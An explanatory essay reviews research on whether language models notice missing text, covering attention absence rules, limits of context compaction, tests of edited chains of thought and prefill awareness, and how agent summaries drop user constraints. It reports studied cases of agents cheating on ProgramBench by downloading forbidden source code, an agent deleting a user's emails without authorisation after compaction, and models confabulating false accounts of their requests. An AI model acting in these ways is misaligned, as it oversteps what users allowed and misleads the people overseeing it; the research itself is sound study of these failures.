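Research on how models work internally has found a way for attention to register that something is absent. Friedman and colleagues broke the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, into "features", patterns of activity that tend to accompany a particular kind of text. They then looked for rules that predict when each feature is active.

One feature seems to mark the end of a web address, because it is active when "com" follows "://". It is weaker when "twitter" also appears. The query at "com" matches "twitter" better than it matches "://", so "twitter" gets most of the attention weight, and its value lowers the feature's activation. The feature's strength therefore depends partly on whether "twitter" is absent. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule.

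In the earlier arithmetic, if "://" is the token with a score of 2, its weight is 0.60. Adding "twitter" with a score of 4 cuts that weight to 0.11, although the score of "://" hasn't changed, because softmax weights always sum to 1.

To test the effect, the researchers took texts that activated a first-layer feature and added one to four copies of a distracting word at the start. On average, the feature's activation became weaker with each copy. Absence rules appear to be common, though the paper's figures range from over a quarter of first-layer features to a majority of the features that simple word patterns describe.

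An absence rule responds to the absence of one particular word. The web-address feature would respond the same way whether a text had never mentioned Twitter or someone had deleted the word, so it can't detect omissions by itself. But a similar rule might help when the model can also see the original. As the model lists the missing lines, a line's presence in the copy could keep it off the list, just as "twitter" suppresses the web-address feature, leaving only the missing ones. Nobody has shown that a model does this.

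No published study appears to trace how a model detects or misses an omission, although Fu and colleagues call for one. The tools for such a study may already exist. Friedman and colleagues mention a concurrent method for explaining why a head attends where it does, which researchers have applied to repeated patterns, antonyms and checks of correctness. To study omissions, researchers could compare a model's internal activity just after a cut with its activity at the same token in the intact text, then disable whatever differed and see whether the answer changed.

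Sileo (2024) offers a rival explanation, also based on attention, in *Attention Overflow*. The study tested whether models could name the numbers missing from a shuffled range and recommend films that weren't already on a list. At around 100 items, the leading models of mid-2024 began to suggest items that were on the list. Sileo argues that a model can avoid repetition only by attending to every item at once, so the difficulty is having too many keys. Fu and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to missing text having no key to attend to.

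Markers would help in either case, because they save the model from checking the whole list. The two accounts differ on short texts, since a ten-line poem with one line missing would still lack a key for that line but would be too short to overload the model. Scores fall on longer poems, which fits Sileo's account better, but the poems in the benchmark have at least 100 lines, so its results can't show which account is right.

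### When the original is gone

An agent whose harness has cut its history has no second version to compare. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, which describes a storage system for agents' histories, set out the resulting limit in a short argument. Let H be the full history and C(H) the shortened one. Because shortening loses information, two different histories can end up the same:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂.

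Suppose a later question has one answer under H₁ and another under H₂. The model receives the same text in both cases, so it cannot determine from that text which case applies.

In the billing-folder session, suppose the manager said not to touch the folder in one history and gave no such rule in another. Both histories could produce the same accurate summary, and a model working from that summary is equally likely to delete the invoices in either case. A larger model or one without attention would face the same limit. An instruction to watch for gaps might make the model more careful, but it would be just as careful if the manager had never given a rule.

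The argument also applies to whether anything is missing at all. H₁ could be a poem that lost its third stanza, and H₂ a poem that never had one. If the remaining words are identical, a reader cannot tell from them which case is true.

In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) connect this limit to one-way communication, a standard problem in computer science. Alice holds some data and sends Bob a single message of limited length. Bob must then use only that message to answer a question Alice didn't know in advance. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest summary that keeps an agent's errors below a given rate is the same size as the shortest message that does so for Bob. This is because both problems consist of the same two functions, one that turns the history (Alice's data) into a message and one that turns the message and a question into an answer. Further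 rounds of compaction can't help, since each works only on the output of the previous round and can't restore what that round lost.

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, put a number on the unavoidable errors. Let B be the number of bits that the shortened memory can hold, U the uncertainty in bits about the answer once the question is known, and N the number of possible answers. When B is less than the question requires, the probability of error P satisfies

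P ≥ (U − B − 1) / log₂ N.

If the answer is a 20-bit code, with all codes equally likely, and the memory holds only 9 bits, the model must be wrong at least (20 − 9 − 1)/20 = 1/2 of the time. The bound is useless for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the manager gave a rule about billing, because U is then at most 1 and the right-hand side is never above zero. The argument from Chai and colleagues is stronger here. If both histories are equally likely and leave the same summary, the model will be wrong half the time whatever it answers.

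These limits apply to what a model can work out from the remaining text. Colaco and Lahjouji distinguish irreversible methods, such as summarising, from reversible ones that can retrieve what was dropped. Chai and colleagues built a reversible method that saves the keys and values of older text and returns the relevant blocks to the model. On long coding tasks, it raised the success rate from 43.8% with compaction alone to 48.4%. An agent that can reopen a file or search a stored transcript can also get around these limits, but it needs some reason to look.

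### Traces of a gap

The argument from identical histories works only if the remaining text could have been complete. Often it couldn't have been, or would be very odd as a complete text, so a reader can infer that something is missing.

| Trace | Example | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Dangling reference | "As clause 14 provides", in a contract that ends at clause 9 | Whether the missing part matters |
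| Broken numbering | Steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 | Whether step 5 was the last |
| Wrong count | "The following six conditions", then five | Whether the writer miscounted |
| Broken syntax | A bracket that opens and never closes | How much text is gone |
| Jump in events | A cake goes into the oven, and in the next sentence Ana throws it away | Whether the writer skipped a step on purpose |
| Summary header | A first message headed "Summary of the conversation so far" | What the summary leaves out |

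*SPARK* (2026), a paper on generating science questions from published literature, includes real examples, from a collection of questions, of references to missing material. One question mentions an amplifier circuit "shown" in a diagram that isn't there. Another begins "Using the results of Section 7.5" and asks for the matrix T that turns one system of equations into another, but the section isn't included.

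A section is certainly missing, but a solver can still recover the rule from the question alone, contrary to what *SPARK* claims. The question includes both systems, and matching their terms gives a T with rows (1, −1, 3), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2).

*Reasoning Core* (2025), a collection of automatically generated puzzles for training models, includes a task in which the model must name the item missing from a sequence. A program takes an unbroken run of numbers, dates or letter combinations, removes one item and shuffles the rest. It never removes the first or last item, because that would leave no gap. For example, removing the last day from the dates 1 to 30 March leaves an unbroken run from 1 to 29 March. Truncation usually removes the end of a document, so it can also leave the numbering intact.

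Before the current generation of chatbots, *Narrative Incoherence Detection* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether models could detect a missing sentence, or one that didn't belong, in a short narrative. Models that worked with individual tokens did better on narratives with fewer sentences, and models that worked with whole sentences did better on longer ones. *MLD-EA* (2024) gives a language model a similar task, with a prompt that suggests following each character's emotions and actions from one sentence to the next. The model outputs the position of the missing sentence, or −1 if none is missing. The −1 option is necessary because stories leave out a great deal on purpose.

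A summary header is the clearest sign that earlier text has been shortened, since an unshortened conversation wouldn't normally begin with one. Whether the model gets a header depends on the harness. According to a survey by Tirmazi and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agent Codex replaces the history with a summary, and Google's Gemini CLI has the model write a structured snapshot. Codex also warns the user that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. A harness that drops whole messages leaves only accidental traces.

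## Cuts in a model's own reasoning

A reasoning model can write a chain of thought thousands of words long. Researchers and developers sometimes shorten it to save money, remove a step that could lead to an unsafe answer, or change a step to find out whether the final answer depends on it. The model then continues from an edited version of its own text. One might expect it to notice these edits more readily than a missing line in someone else's poem.

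The evidence so far suggests that models usually don't notice cuts in their own reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models, which did little better than guessing even when warned that someone might have edited their reasoning. Other experiments show that some models can recognise text that a researcher inserted as if the model had written it, but those experiments all add or replace text rather than only removing it.

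### Six changes to the reasoning

Napa and colleagues had each model answer a question and saved its chain of thought. They then edited the saved text and placed it at the start of the model's response, a technique called prefilling. The model has no other record of what it wrote, so it reads the edited version as its own.

The models were GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, each from a different developer. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (a sample of 200 exam questions across many subjects) and the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME (30 problems). A "step" in the table is one sentence.

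| Change | Could warned models tell that something had changed? | Could they say where, on MMLU-Pro? |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one irrelevant step | More often than for other changes | 42.5 to 89.5% |
| Delete one step | Not tested | Low single digits |
| Delete the last half | Mostly no better than chance on GPQA and MMLU-Pro | Not tested |
| Paraphrase one step | Not tested | Low single digits |
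| Paraphrase all of the reasoning supplied | Modestly above chance at best, often below | Not tested |
| Swap in another model's reasoning on the same question | Modestly above chance at best, sometimes below | Not tested |

In the tests of whether anything had changed, the researchers left a random half of the chains intact, so a model that always answered "no" or never mentioned the subject would score about 50%. The models also scored about 50% when they were given no warning. Napa and colleagues deleted the last half of the reasoning or swapped in another model's reasoning, and the models didn't comment on either change.

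The remaining tests added a warning that someone had direct access to the model's chain of thought and might or might not have modified it. Scores rose only slightly. With the last half of the reasoning removed, most results on GPQA and MMLU-Pro were still not significantly better than chance. Scores were generally higher on the AIME problems, and no model was consistently the best.

Results that are not significantly better than chance are compatible with a weak ability to notice the cuts, but these results rule out a strong one, since a reader who reliably spotted the missing half would score far above 50%. Suppose a model reports a change in 30% of the edited chains and 20% of the intact ones. Its accuracy is the average of 30% and 80%, or 55%. With 200 questions the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so this score could not be distinguished from guessing, even though the model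 has some ability to notice the cuts. On the 30 AIME problems the margin is about 18 points.

A reader would have some evidence of the cut, because reasoning that loses its last half often stops before it reaches a conclusion. But a model may settle on an answer early and spend the rest of the chain checking it. The first half of such a chain could look like a short, complete one, and Napa and colleagues don't separate the two cases.

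The same study also tested whether models notice a change while they are still reasoning. It supplied only the first half of a chain, sometimes edited, and let the model finish the reasoning and answer the question. Accuracy was usually similar or lower. The instructions asked the model to point out changes as it reasoned, but the scoring program read only the verdict in the final answer, so a model could score well without pointing out the change earlier. None of the edits in this part was a deletion, so the results don't show whether a model notices a missing step while reasoning.

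### Finding the changed step

Napa and colleagues edited every chain, told the model what kind of change they had made, and asked where it was. GPT-OSS found an inserted step in 42.5% of cases and Qwen in 89.5%, with the other two models in between. All four found a deleted step at rates in the low single digits.

This looks like the gap between insertions and omissions in AbsenceBench, except that here the model had no original to compare against. But much of the gap probably comes from the choice of inserted step, which was always the same statement about the Amazon rainforest's role in regulating the climate. In the middle of a problem about triangles, that statement is as conspicuous as the Harry Potter lines in AbsenceBench.

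Napa and colleagues tested this by having a language model write a new, on-topic step for each question that didn't follow from the step before. Accuracy fell to well below 50% for every model. This was in the test where models finish a half-written chain, and the question was whether anything had changed, so we don't know how far the 42.5 to 89.5% would fall with on-topic steps. Accuracy that far below chance is also odd, since a model that always said "no" would get about half the answers right. The models may have flagged intact chains more often than edited ones, or the scoring program may have marked unreadable answers as wrong. In either case, the models mostly failed to notice an inserted step that fitted the topic.

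Models located paraphrased steps about as badly as deleted ones, even though a paraphrased step, unlike a deleted one, gives attention something to match. Of the three kinds of change in this experiment, they found only the one that was glaringly out of place, so we can learn little from it about how well models notice missing text in particular.

The scoring may also have been stricter for deletions. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each answer by comparing it with the sentence that the researchers had removed or inserted, without seeing the chain of thought. A model that found an insertion could copy out the rainforest sentence and be marked right. A model that found a deletion might quote the sentences on either side of the cut, but the judge could not tell that this was the correct place and would probably mark the answer wrong.

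Some deletions leave a chain that still reads as complete, for example if the lost sentence was "Let me check that again". In a chain of 50 sentences, a blind guess would be right about 2% of the time, so scores in the low single digits may be no better than guessing. The study has no human baseline to show how many deletions a careful reader could have found.

Models did notice a few of the cuts. In one chain on an econometrics question, the reasoning went through answer choices A to I in order, and the researchers deleted the step about option H. Kimi answered that the chain jumped from G to I without discussing H. It inferred the place and subject of the missing step from the break in the sequence, as any reader could.

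### Whether it helps to be the author

Anyone who read the chain of thought could have given Kimi's answer about option H. Napa and colleagues tested whether having written the chain helps. They gave each model other models' chains on the same questions, with and without changes, and told it that another model had written them. They used two of the changes, deleting the last half and inserting the rainforest sentence.

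On MMLU-Pro, no model was significantly better at detecting changes in its own reasoning than in another model's. GPT-OSS and Kimi scored higher on other models' reasoning for both changes, and in the full results DeepSeek was much better at spotting the rainforest sentence in other models' reasoning than in its own.

A model with private access to how it reasons, or a memory of having written the reasoning, should be better at judging its own text than a stranger's. Equal scores on both therefore count against such self-knowledge. The simplest explanation for them is that the model reads its own reasoning as an outsider would and looks for anything odd. Napa and colleagues draw this conclusion and call the results strong evidence against a form of self-awareness.

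I think "strong" is an overstatement. Most scores for the missing half were close to chance, and two scores near 50% will look alike whether or not the model has a faint advantage on its own text. The rainforest sentence, by contrast, is too easy to notice in anybody's reasoning. A better test would use changes that are hard but possible to find, and that are easier to find if you know the author's habits.

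Evidence also suggests that models process their own writing differently, at least in their answers. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how widely a model spreads its predictions for the next token as it reads a text. They had five open-weight chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then had each model read all of the answers. Every model was more certain of the next token when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect was almost absent in models with around 2 billion parameters and largest in those with around 70 billion.

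So a model's predictions can depend on whether it wrote the text, but this doesn't seem to help it judge whether the text was edited. G. and Lindsey similarly found that models could report that someone had prefilled their response, but that they did so using a different internal mechanism from the one behind the change in certainty. This mechanism operated only just before the model had to give its verdict.

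### Earlier informal tests

The study by Napa and colleagues extends informal tests that Cywiński and others ran in 2025 on two open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Cywiński's group told the models that half of the trials would involve a modified chain of thought. They then cut each chain in half, damaged what was left and let the model continue reasoning. The later study did not combine deletions with continued reasoning.

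Models detected damage more often when there was more of it, but they failed to report even large changes in more than half of the runs. Deleted sentences were much harder to notice than deleted tokens, as one would expect if models respond mainly to broken sentences. Cywiński and others add that chains of thought are often repetitive and a little incoherent, so a model can ignore the missing text and still solve the problem.

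Researchers replaced one sentence of the models' reasoning with "I'm a pirate!" R1 reported a modification in 42.2% of these cases and GPT-OSS in 1.4%. When the replacement was a paraphrase, both models picked it out at about chance level. The researchers found it hard to word the prompt so that GPT-OSS understood that someone could edit its reasoning at all. In a later study, Napa and colleagues told GPT-OSS that there was an inserted step to find, and it located the rainforest sentence 42.5% of the time. The large difference suggests that the wording of the question matters as much as the model's ability to read.

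The model noticed changes more often when they affected what it was trying to do. In one test, the system prompt told R1 to play a harmful medical adviser and warned it that its thoughts might be tampered with. When the researchers inserted a reminder to give accurate and ethical advice, R1 reported tampering in 38% of runs, compared with 2% when they inserted nothing. The reminder contradicted the system prompt, so R1 could have detected it from the contradiction alone.

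Another test shows why false alarms need to be counted. On ordinary questions, R1 almost never claimed that someone had modified an intact chain of thought. When the prompt gave it a reason to answer wrongly on purpose, it falsely made that claim in 20% of cases. Its reasoning had often become confused about which wrong answer to pick, and it attributed the confusion to tampering.

### Words placed in a model's mouth

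The best evidence that a model can check a text against its own earlier intentions comes from Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025). In one experiment, Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the reply. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

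The model may simply have reread the exchange and judged "bread" an unlikely reply, as any outsider would. To test this, Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations (the numbers inside the model as it processes text) that represents "bread" and added it at a point before the forced reply, as if the model had already been thinking of bread. The visible text stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern after the reply had no such effect.

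The visible text was identical in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its internal state from before the reply. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads compare the word in the text with the word the model had been about to produce. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in his tests, but he describes such abilities as highly unreliable.

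*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of closed models, also found that models could sometimes recognise text that wasn't theirs, but not reliably. The researchers collected either-or questions, such as whether a model preferred indie games or blockbusters, that the model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted an argument for the other option into its reply, its earlier turn or a visible "thinking" passage, and asked it afterwards whether someone else had written any of its text.

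Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and gave no false alarms on untouched text. The most effective prompts raised detection in the thinking passages to 95%, so low scores from a single prompt may understate a model's ability. The scores of the open-weight models above may also be too low, since Napa and colleagues tried only one form of warning.

But the models often relied on superficial cues. When another model rewrote the inserted reasoning in its own style, Anthropic's models detected it much more often. In a different test, the software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as a sign that it hadn't written the text. Removing the tags changed the results.

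Wang and colleagues replaced one of the assistant's turns in ordinary conversations and asked the model to continue. Of the 14 models in that part of the study, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked unprompted that the turn wasn't theirs, and they did so rarely.

### Why this doesn't carry over to removed text

If someone inserts a word such as "bread" into a model's output, the model can compare it with what it was about to say and find a mismatch. A deleted reasoning step leaves no foreign word to compare. The model reads the step that follows, which it also wrote and which is usually on topic and in its own style.

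Some trace of a deleted step could still survive in the model's activations. Suppose a model writes a proof and an editor then deletes step 5, so that step 6 directly follows step 4. The activations at the end of step 4 depend only on the text up to that point, so the cut doesn't change them, and they may still contain the plan for step 5. A check like the one Lindsey describes could then detect that step 6 was not what the model had planned. Nobody seems to have tested this. The signal might be weak, because a model could continue from step 4 in many ways and step 6 may be a likely one.

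G. and Lindsey found that models keep an internal measure of how unexpected the latest token was, and that this measure influences how certain their next predictions are. A deletion could raise it, but so could an insertion, a typing error or a sudden change of subject, so even a high value would not show that text had been removed before that token.

The comparison also works only for text that the model planned to write. An agent's harness mostly removes text from other sources, such as the user's instructions, files and search results. If it removed the user's instruction "do not touch the billing folder", the model would have no earlier plan to compare with the remaining text.

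### False beliefs about the request

A model can also be wrong about what the user asked even when the true request is still in its context. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, induced this error in six open-weight reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models were asked to write on one topic but reasoned and wrote about another. When told to quote the request, they nearly always gave the false version.

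Warnings hardly helped, even when they named the true topic. In the four models whose answers Ou could score, fewer than 5% of answers returned to only the true topic under any kind of warning. Sometimes the model explained the contradiction by falsely claiming that the user had changed their mind or made a mistake. This confabulation resembles Claude's explanations for having thought of "bread".

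Ou argues that asking such a model to check itself can't work, because the check relies on the same altered sense of the request. Similarly, a model that has lost an instruction can only compare its plans with the version of the task it still has. But the result shouldn't be read as a prediction about bad summaries, because the warning did correct the models in a control experiment where the false request was ordinary text in the prompt. Ou did not test the larger closed models and leaves open whether they would behave the same way.

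### What would count as representing a gap

A model represents a gap if something in its internal state stands for "text is missing here" and this affects what it does. Correct answers alone don't establish that, because a model that answers "modified" whenever a text looks strange will be right about some deletions without representing that text is missing.

Lindsey sets out four conditions for calling a model's report about itself introspective. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. The state must influence the report internally, not through the model's earlier output. The model must also have registered that it was in that state before saying so. Three of these conditions adapt well to reports of gaps, and I would add a fourth, that the signal must be specific to missing text.

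| Condition | What a test would have to show | Nearest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | More reports of a gap on cut texts than on intact ones, and in the right place | Napa and colleagues: weak detection after a warning, and almost no success in locating a deleted step |
| Specificity | A signal at cuts that is absent at insertions, paraphrases and natural jumps | None; the surprise signal in G. and Lindsey responds to any unlikely token |
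| Dependence | Changing the internal signal changes whether the model reports a gap | Lindsey: shown for an added word |
| Registered beforehand | The signal exists before anyone asks about missing text | G. and Lindsey: judgements about prefilled text form only when the model has to give one |

I have left out Lindsey's condition that the influence must be internal. It excludes anything a model could work out by rereading its own text, which makes sense for testing whether a model can introspect. For gaps, it would rule out most of the useful cases, in which a model infers the loss from the remaining text. Kimi's remark about option H would fail this condition, but it is just what one would want from an agent. The condition matters only for the narrower claim that a model remembers what it lost.

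A model also needn't know what the missing text said to notice that it is gone. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated another of Lindsey's experiments on large open models. They added a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The models could often tell that something was unusual without identifying the concept, and guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". The equivalent for missing text would be a model that says a passage is gone without guessing at its contents.

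*Introspection or entropy?*, a reanalysis of the same experiment using open models, reports that adding a concept made the models more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. A "yes" to a question about injected thoughts is therefore weak evidence on its own that the model noticed one. Lindsey had run a similar check on Claude and found no such increase. A test for gaps would need the same control, because cutting a text might make a model more inclined to agree with any suggestion that something is wrong.

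Researchers could look directly for a representation of a cut by training a probe, a small classifier that reads one fact from a model's activations. They would train it to tell cut texts from intact ones, then test it on new texts that also include insertions and natural jumps. In 2025, Cywiński and others proposed training a probe on edited reasoning to find out whether models register changes that they don't mention. No published probe appears to test for deleted text. The closest work is by G. and Lindsey, who examined activations but compared a model's own text with text written by another model.

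The largest gap in the deletion experiments is that they did not test closed frontier models. Napa and colleagues suspect that these would be the best at noticing changes, but the companies' APIs don't let outsiders prefill the hidden reasoning. Wang and colleagues got around this by putting the reasoning in the visible reply, which they acknowledge is not equivalent, and their main experiments added or replaced text rather than deleting it. The low scores for deleted steps therefore come from four open-weight models available in May 2026.

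## What summaries drop and whether agents go back for it

Compaction removes more text than any of the edits in the tests so far, and the agent must keep working from what is left. Researchers can therefore check separately what the summary left out and whether the agent behaved as though anything was missing.

Researchers have measured fairly well what summaries lose. Summaries usually keep the goal and the state of the work, and often drop rules about how to do it. There is much less evidence about whether agents notice the loss. In the experiments below, agents mostly carried on from a faulty summary as if it were complete, and the clearest case of an agent searching for lost text came after the prompt asked it to.

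### Five ways to compact the same agent

Salle and colleagues ran four models in the same harness, OpenCode, so that differences in tools or system prompts would not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have context windows of about a million tokens, and GPT-5.3-Codex has one of 400,000. The agents worked for hours on tasks from three benchmarks. In PaperBench they write code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench they rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. In PostTrainBench they have ten hours and one graphics card to train a small language model further and improve it.

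The researchers compared five compaction methods, starting each one when the context reached 160,000 tokens. The table shows their effect on PaperBench for the three models that compacted often.

| Method | Effect on PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| The agent's own model writes a summary (the default) | GPT-5.4 scores 0.59 and GPT-5.3-Codex 0.38 |
| The harness also clears old tool results | Close to the default for all three models |
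| The harness also saves the full history to a file | Close to the default for Claude and GPT-5.4; GPT-5.3-Codex falls to about 0.24 |
| The harness deletes old reasoning before the summary | GPT-5.4 falls to 0.43; no drop for the other two |
| A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary | No clear change for Claude; GPT-5.4 falls to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex to 0.18 |

No method clearly beat the default on any benchmark. The researchers ran each task only twice per setting and used three PaperBench papers, so each PaperBench average comes from about six runs.

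They also varied the point at which compaction started, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the two OpenAI models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average and Claude about five times. At the highest, none of the three averaged more than two. Claude's and GPT-5.4's scores stayed about the same across these settings. GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench score rose from 0.38 to about 0.60 once compaction started at 260,000 tokens or later, but its ProgramBench score stayed level. The PostTrainBench scores varied too much to show a trend, and Gemini compacted so rarely that its results provide little evidence.

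Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the tasks' fixed goal and to the agent's work being saved on disk. An agent that has forgotten its progress can read it from its own files, but those files don't contain a rule that exists only in the conversation.

### The three rules

The ProgramBench prompt sets three rules. The agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation instead of a wrapper around the existing program. The rules appear only in the user's first message. In this harness the summary replaces the whole history, including that message, so the agent still sees a rule only if the summary restates it. The summary request does ask for constraints that should persist.

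Claude Sonnet 5 read each summary and recorded which of the three rules it still contained. On average, the first summary in a run was missing 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93, the fifteenth 2.41 and the thirtieth 2.65. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries by hand without seeing the model's verdicts, and the two agreed closely. In 16 of their 21 disagreements, the model had marked a rule as kept that the researcher had marked as dropped, so the real losses may be slightly larger.

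| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number missing, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

The rise over time may partly reflect differences between models. Claude lost the fewest rules and compacted least often, so most of the runs that reached a thirtieth compaction were probably GPT runs. The average of 2.65 at that point is close to what GPT-5.3-Codex lost in a typical summary. Some of the rise is probably real, though, because a later summary can't restore a lost rule.

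Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue, and that it can continue without the rules. The summaries of real users' sessions fit this explanation.

### Losses in real sessions

SWE-chat is a collection of recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions that included a compaction and had Claude Sonnet 5 list the constraints that users had set beforehand and that still applied. It found 269. The next summary dropped 19% of them, or 24.5% when GPT-5.6 Sol judged the same summaries.

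Summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, such as working through a list in order or pausing for review, and 36.8% of limits on scope, such as leaving a certain file alone. The second judge also found far more loss in the last two groups than in feature requirements. There were only 39 process instructions, so the true rate for that group could plausibly be from about a quarter to a half, but even the low end is well above the rate for feature requirements.

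The pattern makes the losses harder to notice. An agent that has lost a feature requirement may find the feature half-built in the code, but one that has lost an instruction to leave a file alone will see nothing unusual about the file.

### Constraints planted in long conversations

Losses were much heavier in ConPACT, a test suite that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (not the group that studied prefilled replies) describe in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). They wrote 15 "side constraints", instructions that limit how the model may do a task without changing the task itself, and planted them in 150 long conversations. These were split equally between chats, sessions with tools, and research sessions with a single user request. By default, each conversation was about 100,000 tokens long, and the constraint appeared once, in the user's first message, introduced with "For the rest of this session".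 GPT-5.4 then judged whether the constraint was still in the compacted text.

On average, 17% of the constraints survived, but the result depended heavily on the method. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none, as expected for constraints given at the start. In longer conversations of 220,000 tokens, GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. Preferences tended to survive best and process instructions worst, which agrees with SWE-chat.

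In the sessions with tools, retention of constraints reached about 90% when the conversation was 10,000 tokens long, and it fell as conversations grew. The summaries stayed about the same size, so in a long conversation they had to cover ten times as much text in the same space. Constraints were usually retained more often if they were placed nearer the end or began with "This is an important constraint". With one model and summary prompt, that phrase raised retention from 24.4% to 38.3%.

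The gap between 17% here and 81% in SWE-chat probably has several causes. Most of the ConPACT models were smaller open-weight ones, while the SWE-chat summaries came from Claude Code. The planted constraints also had little to do with the surrounding text. Each long chat joined about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably have treated an instruction from the first one as out of date. But Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real bug reports, using the coding sessions where agents worked on those reports, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

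To measure the effect on behaviour, they asked a model to choose between two actions, one of which broke the constraint. They then calculated "effective retention":

ER = (c − c₀) / (c₁ − c₀)

Here c is the share of answers that follow the constraint after compaction, c₀ is the share when the user never gave the constraint, and c₁ is the share when the constraint appears immediately after the summary. Suppose the model picks the permitted action 50% of the time by default, 98% of the time when the constraint follows the summary, and 56% of the time after compaction. Then ER is 6/48, or 0.125, so compaction has removed seven-eighths of the constraint's effect. In the tests, about 54% of answers complied after compaction, averaged over the methods, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

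This format can't show whether a model noticed the loss, because the only possible answers were A and B. A model that suspected an instruction was missing could not ask the user about it.

Wang and colleagues also found a remedy that doesn't depend on the agent noticing an omission. A small model reads each user message as it arrives and copies any constraint into a separate list, which the harness attaches to every summary. More than 90% of the constraints survived, and compliance rose to between 93.4% and 96.3%. Telling the summariser to preserve every constraint helped less; retention on the joined chats stayed below 40%.

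### Did agents break the rules they had lost?

A lost rule does no harm if the agent is never in a situation where it would break it. Salle and colleagues checked the ProgramBench runs for cheating, such as downloading the original program's source code. They write in the main text that cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain when it started. Their appendix supports this only for Claude. It gives the following counts of runs in which the agent broke a rule.

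| Model | Runs that broke a rule | Before the first compaction | Later, rule missing from the latest summary | Later, rule still in the latest summary | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

In most of the GPT runs, the model broke a rule only after a summary had dropped it. But the GPT models' summaries dropped most of the rules nearly every time, so violations would usually have come after the rule was dropped even if dropping it had no effect.

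For a fairer comparison, the researchers took 60 runs with no cheating before the first compaction and tracked each rule after each summary. Agents broke the rule in 23 of the 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%) and in 3 of the 1,040 where the summary had kept it (0.3%). The rate was twice as high for dropped rules, but a difference this large would occur by chance about a third of the time. All 26 violations concerned the internet rule. In SWE-chat, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept (19%), a difference that could also be due to chance.

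An agent can also break a rule first and then leave it out of the summary. Salle and colleagues point out that a model that is already cheating has little reason to include the rule against cheating.

Wang and colleagues found a much clearer effect in an experiment modelled on a reported case in which an agent deleted a user's email. They asked a GPT-OSS-120B agent to suggest emails for deletion and added, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but didn't authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

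The summary had lost the constraint in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 (37%), but in only 2 of the 25 sessions where the constraint survived (8%). When the researchers repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction, using the same summaries, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. So losing the constraint did contribute to the deletions, at least for this model. The deletions that remained show that the summaries also did harm in other ways. In one session, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into an instruction to delete promotional and spam emails, which was a complete and plausible task with no gap for the agent to notice.

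In the other 47 sessions where the constraint was lost, the agent deleted nothing. This doesn't show that the agent noticed the loss, because it may have gone on listing emails.

### The saved history

In one of the five methods in OpenCode, agents could directly recover what they had lost. The harness saved every message and tool result to a file before each compaction, and the summary gave the file's location. An agent could have found all three of the user's rules by reading the start of the file.

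The file didn't improve scores on any benchmark. Salle and colleagues do not report how often agents opened it, so the result has several possible explanations. The agents may have left the file alone because the summary seemed complete, or read it and learned nothing they couldn't get from their own work on disk. Reading it may even have done harm, since a saved history of 160,000 tokens would fill the context again and trigger another compaction. This could explain why GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with the file, although the drop may be noise with so few runs.

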